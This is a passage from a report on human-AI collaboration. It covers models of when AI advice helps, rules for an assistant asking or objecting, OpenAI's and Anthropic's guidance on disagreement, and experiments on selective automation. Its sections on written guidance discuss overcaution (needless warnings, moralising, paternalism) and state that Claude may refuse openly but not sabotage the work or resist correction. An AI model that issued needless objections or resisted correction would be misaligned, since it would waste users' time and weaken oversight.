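When the weaker AI has an overlap of 0.5, its information is worth 0.0205 to the manager, who loses 0.0042 by misusing it, so the advice helps. At an overlap of 0.9, the information is worth only 0.0013 and the manager loses 0.0177 by misusing it, so the manager would do better without the advice. The stronger AI greatly improves the manager's estimate, but the AI alone does slightly better than the manager with its advice.

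Besides augmentation and complementarity, Amin and colleagues distinguish impairment, in which the AI makes the person worse, and use "automation" for the range in which the AI alone does best. For the same manager, their formulas give these ranges of AI precision:

| Overlap | Manager alone is best | Manager with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never | Below 6.2 | Above 6.2 |
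| 0.7 | Below 2 | 2 to 4.8 | Above 4.8 |
| 0.9 | Below 4 | Never | Above 4 |

Even a weak AI helps when overlap is 0.5 or less. Above that, the AI does harm unless its precision exceeds (1 + h)(2k − 1). Once overlap reaches ½ + h ÷ (2(1 + h)), which is 0.9 for this manager, assistance is never the best arrangement. The AI can then improve the manager's estimates only when it is good enough to do better without the manager.

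### Whether people really double-count

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, tests a version of the model for yes-or-no decisions. It adds a measure of trust, meaning the weight a person gives the AI's evidence relative to the weight it deserves. Low trust limits the harm from double-counting, but it also leads the person to underuse good advice. If a person neglects correlation and trusts the AI fully, a weak AI can harm them when overlap exceeds 0.5. At half that trust, the threshold rises to 0.75.

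The data come from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI. Their accuracy rose from 61% alone to 82% with an AI. Workers paired with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. Those paired with Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model from Meta, scored 79.5%, about the same as the model's 78.7% alone.

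These workers' main problem was that they trusted the AI too little, giving its evidence little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. The data ruled out the extreme form of correlation neglect, in which people completely ignore the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's, but could not show how much of the overlap people noticed. Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap at only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, so there was little to double-count. The overlap may be far larger for specialists reading the same scan as an AI than for online workers answering quiz questions.

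The difference between the two AIs also suggests that overlap depends on the system and not only on the subject. The subject did matter, since overlap was about 0.20 in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning.

Kong and colleagues then simulated a rule for settling disagreements between worker and AI, using the worker's stated confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and raised accuracy to 87.7%. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. Unlike the rule, the workers could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning.

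### Limits on complementarity

Using advice better has limited benefit if the person and the AI tend to be wrong about the same cases. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, study rules that combine two answers and two confidence ratings into a single answer. They measure the overlap in errors by their correlation, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both parties always err on the same cases. For the accounts clerk and the AI that judged 100 expense items in the earlier example, the correlation is about 0.15.

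According to Guo and colleagues, when the correlation between the person's errors and the AI's is above a certain threshold, no rule that chooses between their answers by confidence can beat the better of the two parties. When their errors mostly coincide, the person and the AI seldom disagree, and when they do, neither tends to be confident, so their confidence gives little help in choosing between them.

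The paper's reasoning is more convincing than its correlation threshold. The formula for the threshold is accurate only when both parties do little better than chance. When each party is right 80% of the time, the formula gives a threshold of 3.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. The paper's plain-English explanation gives 0.8 for the same case. It then says that more accurate partners need a lower correlation, even though the approximation it just used rises with accuracy.

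The claim of strict impossibility also conflicts with the model of Kong and colleagues, which makes similar statistical assumptions. In that model, a person who combines the evidence perfectly always outperforms both parties unless one party's evidence contains the other's. Guo and colleagues say that no rule based on confidence is likely to improve on either of two radiologists who are each 75% accurate and whose errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best possible joint accuracy in this example is about 75.2% under the formulas of Kong and colleagues. A high correlation therefore seems to make the gain negligible, but not impossible.

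Evidence from image labelling is consistent with both interpretations. Guo and colleagues analysed 4,000 human-AI pairs. When the correlation was below the threshold, combining the pair's answers outperformed the better partner alone by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Above the threshold, the gain was 0.3 points, which could have been due to chance. The analysis does not cover discussions in which a person and an AI reach an answer that neither had proposed.

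In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider fixed rules that turn two forecasters' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision. They show that unless a rule nearly always follows the same forecaster, it does worse in some situations than the less accurate of the two.

This can happen because calibration describes each forecaster separately. If a clerk and an AI are both calibrated, 70% of the items that the clerk gives a 70% chance of being allowed are allowed, and the same holds for the AI. But calibration doesn't show how often an item is allowed when the clerk puts the chance at 70% and the AI puts it at 40%. To find that out, a company needs records of both forecasts on the same items. Peng and colleagues do identify one arrangement with a guarantee, in which one party corrects only the other's obvious errors. An AI that challenges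 a person only over clear mistakes would fit that description.

### Whether automation eventually wins

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" if AI keeps improving and people's use of it does not. The second condition is essential because, in their model, someone who uses the AI's information perfectly never does worse than the AI alone. Better training or a clearer display could therefore postpone the point at which automation does better than assistance.

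Learning may not be enough to keep people involved, however. In the worked example, a manager who uses the stronger AI perfectly has a loss of 0.123, compared with 0.125 for the AI alone. The loss doesn't include the manager's time. If the model added a penalty for asking the manager, as the reject option does, even a manager who used the AI perfectly might not be worth consulting.

The conclusion also assumes that the AI will eventually have much of what the person knows. The paper's formulas imply that the AI alone can beat the assisted person only if it has more than half of the person's clues. At an overlap of 0.5, the AI in the example overtakes the assisted manager when it has about 78% of the manager's clues. The AI could well reach that level if all the evidence is in a scan or a database, but this is less likely if the manager learns a lot from conversations that nobody records.

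Both parties in the model also try to minimise the same loss. In practice, a hospital may worry more about the cost of unnecessary treatment, and a patient more about a missed disease. An AI built around the hospital's priorities could estimate the probability of disease better than the patient's doctor and still make a worse decision for the patient. Its accuracy would then justify using its estimate, but not letting it decide on treatment.

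The model also measures only accuracy. It leaves out responsibility, job satisfaction, and the learning that Tsim and Gutoreva want to protect. It treats the person's ability as fixed, so if delegating weakens the managers' skill, a later comparison would favour the AI partly because of that loss.

Finally, the model compares arrangements that apply to every case, whereas a company can automate some cases and send others to people. In the wildlife photographs that Bondi and colleagues used, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the AI 97.2%. Always choosing the better of the two for each photograph would have raised accuracy to 99.4%. No real system could choose that well, and the calculation used the judgements of volunteers who had worked without AI. But the researchers estimated that sending just 1% of the photographs to people would still be more accurate than using the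 AI alone.

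## Models and written rules for asking, warning and objecting

The rules for deferral apply when an AI is unsure of the right answer. An assistant may also be unsure what the person wants, or suspect that the person is about to make a mistake. It can then ask a question or raise an objection, but both take the person's time, and an objection can talk someone out of a good decision.

### Acting, asking or staying silent

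Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) is the standard work on when a program should ask the user. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program can take the next step. Horvitz's example is LookOut, a program that worked inside Microsoft's Outlook email software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to check the calendar or make an appointment. It then filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

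LookOut chose the option with the highest expected utility, where utility is a score from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The paper describes the method in symbols, so the scores below are invented to illustrate it.

| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Stay silent | 0.6 | 1.0 |

If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the expected utility of each option is the average of its two scores, weighted by p and 1 − p:

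- Act: 0.4 + 0.6p
- Ask: 0.8 + 0.1p
- Stay silent: 1 − 0.4p

Silence and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.4p = 0.8 + 0.1p, which gives p = 0.4. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.8 + 0.1p = 0.4 + 0.6p, which gives p = 0.8. LookOut should therefore stay silent below 40%, ask between 40% and 80%, and act above 80%. If it couldn't ask, it would have a single threshold at 60%.

Each threshold is calculated the same way. It is the loss from choosing the bolder option when the user doesn't want the appointment, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from choosing it when they do. Acting instead of asking loses 0.4 if the user doesn't want the appointment and gains 0.1 if they do, so the threshold is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 80%.

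The thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone who is concentrating on other work. If this lowered the window's score from 0.4 to 0, LookOut would need to be 89% sure before acting. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold for acting. LookOut's users could change the scores or set the two thresholds themselves.

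When LookOut couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with longer messages before being offered help, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. The paper reports no comparison of people working with and without LookOut, so it justifies the thresholds by expected utility, without evidence that users got more done.

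### What a clarifying question is worth

A question is useful only if the answer could change what the assistant does. Decision theorists measure a question's usefulness by the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the decision from knowing the answer.

Suppose LookOut estimates a 60% chance that the user wants an appointment. Acting and doing nothing both have an expected utility of 0.76. With the user's answer, the program could always choose correctly and score 1, a gain of 0.24. Asking lowers utility by 0.1 if the user wants the appointment and by 0.2 if not, which averages 0.14. The net gain is 0.10, so the question is worth asking.

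At 90%, the answer adds only 0.06 to expected utility, because acting without asking is nearly always right, and asking the question subtracts 0.11. The answer adds most at 60%, where the program would otherwise have no reason to prefer acting to silence. If asking always subtracted more than 0.24, LookOut should never ask, however unsure it was.

These figures rest on the assumption that the user answers correctly. People sometimes approve a request without reading it, in which case asking takes time and gives the assistant no information.

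Assistants now do longer jobs, in which one unanswered question can hold up hours of work. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes OpenAI's advice to developers who use that model, which came out in November 2026. OpenAI suggests prompting it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. Under the suggested prompts, the model stops to ask if the scope of the task changes greatly, if it is blocked or if the user has to make a decision, and it checks before doing anything irreversible.

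Horvitz's method supports this advice. A wrong assumption does less harm if the user can see and undo it, so the assistant needs less confidence to go ahead. Search Engine Journal also describes a tool that lets the model ask the user a question while continuing work that doesn't depend on the answer. Asking then delays the work less, so it is worthwhile over a wider range of probabilities.

### When an objection is worth making

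Horvitz's method deals with uncertainty about what a person wants, and not with whether they are wrong to want it. An assistant deciding whether to object also has to allow for the person's reaction, since an objection changes nothing if the person ignores it. The following rule is an illustration of how these considerations fit together, not a tested model. The assistant should object when

p × a × G > (1 − p) × b × H + c

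Here p is the probability that the objection is right. The person follows the objection with probability a if it is right and b if it is wrong. G is the gain from correcting a real mistake, H is the harm from abandoning a good choice, and c is the loss from the interruption.

Suppose the employee is about to claim for wine at dinner, and the assistant thinks there is a 30% chance that the wine breaks company policy. If it does, removing it from the claim now saves the company £10 of staff time. If the policy allows it, an employee who removes it loses £10 they were owed. Reading the objection takes 20p worth of the employee's time. Suppose also that employees accept 60% of correct objections.

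The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.6 × £10, or £1.80. If employees also give way to 20% of wrong objections, the expected cost is 0.7 × 0.2 × £10 + £0.20, or £1.60, so the assistant should object. If they give way to 30% of wrong objections, the cost rises to £2.30, so it should keep quiet. The assistant is equally accurate in both cases, and only the employees' ability to recognise a wrong objection differs.

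Rearranging the rule gives the lowest probability at which the assistant should object, which is (bH + c) ÷ (aG + bH). With the other figures unchanged:

| Share of wrong objections that employees accept | Object if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3% |
| 20% | 28% |
| 30% | 36% |
| 60% | 52% |

In the last row, employees accept right and wrong objections equally often, so they add no judgement of their own. The assistant should then object only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. In the first row, employees never accept a wrong objection, so even a faint suspicion is worth mentioning. Berger and colleagues concluded that people are not good at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. An assistant therefore can't count on its users being close to the first row.

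The difference in harm between a missed problem and a false alarm can matter more than any of this. Suppose an employee is about to pay a £4,000 invoice from a supplier whose bank details have just changed, which can be a sign of fraud. If the assistant objects, the employee delays the payment and phones the supplier, which costs £20. Assume that employees do this for every false alarm but for only 90% of real frauds, and that reading the warning costs £1. The objection is still worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above 0.6%.

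The rule treats each objection separately and assumes that the person either gives way or carries on. In practice, an objection may lead someone to a third option, such as adding a note that a client was at the dinner. It may also affect how seriously they take the next objection.

### Why most warnings can be wrong

Most decisions that an assistant checks are correct, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more wrong warnings than right ones. Suppose staff make 1,000 decisions and 50 are mistakes. One checker catches 80% of the mistakes and wrongly flags 10% of the correct decisions. A more cautious checker catches 60% and wrongly flags 2%.

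| | First checker | Cautious checker |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes caught | 40 | 30 |
| Mistakes missed | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms | 95 | 19 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 30% | 61% |

The share of warnings that are right depends on how often people make mistakes as well as on the checker. If more experienced staff made only 10 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, about 7% of the first checker's warnings would be right. If its developers tested it on files of which half contained mistakes, 89% of its warnings would be right. A checker can therefore look reliable in testing even if most of its warnings in use are wrong.

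The objection rule can help choose between the two checkers. With the figures from the wine example, and employees who accept 20% of wrong objections, the first checker produces a net gain of £23 over the 1,000 decisions and the cautious one produces £132. The first does better only if employees accept fewer than about 6% of its wrong objections, or if correcting a mistake is worth more than about £28.

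Even then, the first checker could lose its advantage if its false alarms made employees less willing to listen. If correcting a mistake were worth £50, the first checker would be better if employees accepted 60% of correct warnings from either checker. If they accepted less than about 53% of the first checker's correct warnings but still 60% of the cautious checker's, the cautious one would be better.

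Laboratory research suggests that people respond less to unreliable alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave participants a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine. About nine in ten participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were genuine, a pattern psychologists call probability matching.

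With probability matching, the staff in the example would leave many of the caught mistakes uncorrected. If they acted on 30% of the first checker's warnings without being able to tell which were right, they would correct about 12 of the 40 mistakes it caught. If they acted on 61% of the cautious checker's warnings, they would correct about 18 of the 30 it caught. The cautious checker would therefore lead to more corrections, even though it catches fewer mistakes.

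False alarms can also affect what people do when there is no warning. Alarm researchers distinguish compliance, which is responding when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on when it is silent. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had participants do a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch for system failures. An aid prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas one prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance. False alarms also hurt overall performance more than misses did.

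The effect is not universal. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for it among working air traffic controllers. Nearly half of the alerts about possible conflicts between aircraft were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore an alert. One possible reason is that a controller can see why two aircraft flying close together set off an alert, even when they are in no danger. An assistant that gives a checkable reason for its objection may keep people's attention in the same way, though controllers may also pay attention because ignoring a real alert could kill people. How clinicians responded to real alerts in Kenyan and Nigerian trials is a closer comparison for AI assistants.

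### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers of general-purpose assistants can't assign probabilities and values to the outcomes of every conversation, so they write general guidance and train their models to follow it. OpenAI's guidance is the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

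When the model disagrees with a user, the Spec has it raise its concern and then leave the decision to the user. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the Spec's main example, in which a user may later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made". The Spec says that a model that privately decides what people "really" want would risk "paternalism or worse".

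Several other examples in the Spec concern when to ask and when to go ahead. Most of those below come from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. The peanut allergy example comes from Mowshowitz, and the one about job offers comes from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026).

| Situation | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| A user who asked for help to avoid impulsive orders of sweets now wants a chocolate cake | Ask, then order it if the user confirms the exception |
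| The same user orders cupcakes for a child's class | Order them without asking |
| A user orders pad thai, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy | Ask whether to add a note before ordering |
| A user has authorised payment of a supplier's regular invoices under $5,000, but the bank details have changed | Stop before paying |
| A user comparing job offers once said that predictable hours mattered | Use that preference, say so, and let the user correct it |

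These answers fit Horvitz's method well. A question about peanuts takes seconds and could prevent a medical emergency. The cupcakes are clearly not an impulsive treat for the user, so asking would only annoy them. In the job comparison, a mistaken assumption does little harm because the user can see and change it.

Mowshowitz argues that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A harder case would be an employee who has talked about leaving for months and, late one night, asks the assistant to send a resignation letter. The employee may be reacting to a bad day or carrying out a settled decision. The Spec allows the model to mention overlooked consequences "when appropriate", but doesn't define how likely or serious a mistake must be to justify a warning.

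Mowshowitz also disagrees with the rule about sweets, under which a later instruction from the user overrides an earlier one. Mowshowitz thinks people who know they will be tempted should be able to make their own rules harder to undo. OpenAI's choice respects what the user wants now, but it gives them less protection from the impulse they asked the assistant to help them resist.

Disagreement is also of little use if the assistant adjusts its views to please the user. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that under OpenAI's Model Spec, users may ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not infer that preference from what it thinks they want to hear. For example, a user who mentions being a committed Democrat should still get both sides of a Supreme Court decision.

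Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The constitution's advice on ordinary disagreement is much like OpenAI's. Claude should point out when a course of action seems mistaken and then respect the decision of the person it is working for. It should give its opinion and be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". When someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favour their autonomy over concern for their welfare.

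Under the constitution, Claude should also limit interruptions on long tasks by looking for ways to ask questions without stopping work, or by making choices that are clear and reversible. It should take the most care just before a potentially destructive action. Anthropic counts needless caveats and unrequested moralising as failures, so Claude has reason to avoid giving unnecessary warnings as well as missing necessary ones.

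The two companies differ more on what a model may do when it still disagrees after raising its concern. Anthropic allows Claude to act as a conscientious objector and openly refuse to help with something it considers unethical, even at Anthropic's request, but it may not lie, sabotage the work or resist correction. OpenAI relies more on a chain of command, in which the company sets limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within both. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI argues that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society would make the company a judge of morality on a very broad scale. Its models may still refuse requests that cross the limits it has set, and in the new Spec OpenAI asks them to report disagreements with decisions about their oversight.

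Mowshowitz describes the broader difference as one between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. The difference probably matters little for the resignation letter. Both companies would let the assistant voice a concern once and then send the letter, and both let the model judge whether the concern is worth voicing.

Leaving this to judgement is reasonable because nobody can list every situation in advance. But both documents mainly protect the person's right to decide, and the objection rule shows that this isn't enough to make objections useful. If users give way to wrong objections as readily as to right ones, they gain little from having the final say. Developers could measure how often users give way by having an assistant object to choices known to be good or bad, then use the results to decide how confident it should be before it objects.

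Written guidance also describes how a company wants its models to behave, and the models may not always follow it. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. When OpenAI evaluated its models against an earlier version, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. The evaluation covered only text conversations, so it did not test whether a model working on its own would stop a payment when a supplier's bank details changed.

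## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

Mathematical models predict that a person with AI advice will sometimes do worse than the AI alone, but the companies' written guidance mostly leaves the final decision to the person. Hundreds of experiments now provide evidence on whether this reduces accuracy.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. It covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. A search of three databases found 5,126 papers, of which 74 met these criteria. They reported 106 experiments, many of which tested several arrangements or measured several outcomes, so the analysis includes 370 separate comparisons, known as effect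 sizes.

The experiments measured different things, such as the share of images people classified correctly or the error in their estimates of house prices. To put the results on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary), with a correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means one group averaged 5 points more than the other. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

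| Person and AI together, compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, on decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
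| The better of the two, on creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The experiments therefore found augmentation but, on average, no complementarity. The 0.64 estimate may be somewhat too high, because smaller studies reported larger gains, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. The comparison with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone showed no such pattern.

Results also varied widely around the averages. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation in the results for complementarity came from real differences between experiments rather than chance. A hospital or an accounts office therefore can't assume that its own result would be close to −0.23.

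### Why it matters who is better alone

The results depend partly on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the AI was 73% accurate both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People judged 55% of the reviews correctly on their own and 69% with the AI, so leaving the reviews to the AI would have been more accurate. They identified 81% of the birds correctly on their own and 90% with the AI, which was better than either did alone.

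Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler possibility is that people move only part of the way towards the AI's answers. In more than 95% of the arrangements studied, the person made the final decision after hearing from the AI. Someone this cautious will do worse than the AI when the AI is better at the task, as the accounts clerk did in the earlier example, but the caution does little harm when the AI is worse. The pooled results fit both explanations.

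The difference between decision and creation tasks is less certain than it may appear in the table. In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produced open-ended work such as text or images. The results show that creation tasks went better than decision tasks, but only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from creation tasks, too few to show that people and AI together beat both people alone and AI alone.

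One explanation is that creation tasks are easier to divide. A person can supply the idea for a picture and let the AI fill in the details, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then picked an answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which the researchers assigned the person and the AI separate parts of a task in advance. The average result of those three was positive (0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily have been chance.

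### Experiments with generative AI

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were classifiers, and that the experiments came before today's leading language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who also wrote the 2024 meta-analysis, have since addressed this in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). They used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI and extract the data, and they can rerun the process as new papers appear. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis.

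Again, people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second figure uses only 171 effect sizes because most experiments still don't measure the AI alone. Its exact size is doubtful, since it shrinks to −0.20 without the most unusual experiments, but it remains negative. Because all the papers had passed peer review, which takes time, many of the experiments probably used models that are now out of date.

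AI agents make errors of their own when they read papers, so the researchers had an agent built on another company's model recheck 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers, and found no wrong numbers among the extracted results. However, two AI models may make the same mistakes, and the researchers' own checks were equally small.

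*AutoAnalysis* also gives some support for dividing the work. Experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task had better results than the others, whether the pair was compared with the person alone or with the better of the two. However, the researchers tested many such factors one at a time, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Learning when to trust the AI

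People may use AI badly in experiments because they get little chance to learn how good it is. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) examines what participants could have learned in the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study consisted of one session of 30 cases with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any participants who found out the right answer after each case.

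The average effect of combining people and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was 0.12 in studies that gave this feedback and −0.17 in those that didn't. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is weak. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers, with averages of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. An AI can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, and people who never see the right answer can't learn which explanations to believe.

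This may be why the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect of explanations. Explanations could have helped in some studies because people got feedback, and hurt in others because they didn't. But only 24 effect sizes came from studies with both explanations and feedback, and no study assigned feedback at random. Some workplaces may also be unable to provide feedback. For example, a doctor may never learn that a patient they sent home was ill.

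### Radiologists who saw an AI's predictions

Even experienced people can fail to combine AI advice well with what they know. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, first reported in 2023, in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays. They saw some images alone and others with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged their accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

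The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Clinical histories, which the AI did not have, did improve it. The usual argument for keeping people involved is that they have useful information the AI lacks. The radiologists had such information but failed to combine it with the AI's. The predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

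The radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's reading of the X-ray. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, an error called correlation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless radiologists can overcome these errors, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with the AI's advice.

### When to take a case away from the person

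Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) turned this idea into a general method and tested it in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They consider yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. The AI gives a calibrated probability, x, that the answer is yes, and V(x) is the probability that a person who has seen x will answer correctly. The researchers estimate V(x) by showing people x on many cases and counting how often those people are right at each value of x.

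An AI working alone would choose the likelier answer, so it would be right with probability max(x, 1 − x), the larger of the two numbers. At x = 0.8 it would answer yes and be right 80% of the time, and at x = 0.2 it would answer no and also be right 80% of the time. The rule is to automate a case if V(x) is below max(x, 1 − x), and otherwise to give it to a person. These estimates come from the researchers' fact-checking experiment:

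| AI's probability that a statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees the probability is right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | Automate |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Ask the person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | Automate |

People who see the AI's probability may still do worse than the AI because they overrate their own judgement, distrust the AI or stop making an effort. The system's designer doesn't need to know which of these is the cause, since V(x) already includes the effect of all three.

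V(x) can also be used to decide how much to tell people. Suppose an AI gives half of a set of statements a 30% chance of being true and the other half a 70% chance. The AI could show each figure, or it could report 50% for all of them, which is correct for the set as a whole. Reporting 50% withholds information but might make people check more carefully. It is better only if people's accuracy when shown 50% is higher than the average of their accuracy when shown 30% and 70%, and the experiment gave no sign that it was.

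These calculations assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the assistant words it or which cases it has grouped together. If the assumption holds, a company can estimate V(x) once and use it to predict how well untried arrangements would work.

### The fact-checking experiment

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 online participants each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of which were true. Each statement appeared beside a probability from GPT-4o, which had no internet access. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of a larger prize.

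Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly what GPT-4o would have scored alone (73.3%), but there were large differences between cases. Participants did better than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and worse when it was more confident.

The researchers used these results to design five policies and predict how accurate each would be. In September 2024, they tested the policies on new participants, who each worked under all five.

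| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, show people the AI's probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases, let people judge the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People judge every case and see one of three broad AI signals | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People judge every case and see the AI's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
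| People judge every case without the AI's view | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Selective automation, in which the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people judged the rest, was the most accurate approach. When people saw the AI's probability for their cases, it was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone and 2.6 points more accurate than having people judge every case with the AI's advice. Showing them that probability added only 0.2 points, which could have been chance. The AI was unsure about those cases, and a probability near 50% gives a person little information.

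Nearly all of this complementarity came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. The division also saved labour. Averaged over all the statements, people spent about 16 seconds on each when the AI settled the cases it was confident about and people did not see its assessment of the rest, compared with about 45 seconds when they judged every case with the AI's exact probability shown.

The predictions were close, which suggests that the method's main assumption was good enough for this task. The largest error was for people working without the AI's view. They did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because statements on which the AI was confident were also a little easier for people.

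Participants fell short on the AI's confident cases mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely unsure, but this reduced accuracy only slightly.

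The radiologists had made a different mistake, giving too little weight to the AI's evidence. On a scale where 1 is the correct weight for independent evidence, they gave the AI's evidence 0.26 and their own 0.87. The fact-checkers gave the AI's 0.8 and their own 1.6. The researchers suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overrate themselves but be more open to advice. If so, telling people how accurate the AI is might help radiologists more than amateurs, who would learn more from seeing their own error rates.

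Other ways of combining the same judgements would have gained little. A statistical rule that combined the AI's probability with each participant's own estimate reached 75.3%, barely above selective automation. The experiment didn't test discussion between a person and the AI.

### Replacing GPT-4o with a stronger model

GPT-4o was a leading model when the experiment ran. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky calculate what would change if the AI were GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026, with web search. They keep the V(x) of the 2024 participants and replace GPT-4o's probabilities with Sol's on a sample of 5,000 statements.

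| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People judge every case and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best selective automation | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Having a person judge every case with the AI's advice was slightly better than using the AI alone with GPT-4o, but would be 3.4 points worse with Sol. Under the best policy for Sol, people would still receive about one case in seven, but mostly cases on which they are only slightly better than the AI. The gain from involving people falls from 2.3 points with GPT-4o to 0.4 with Sol.

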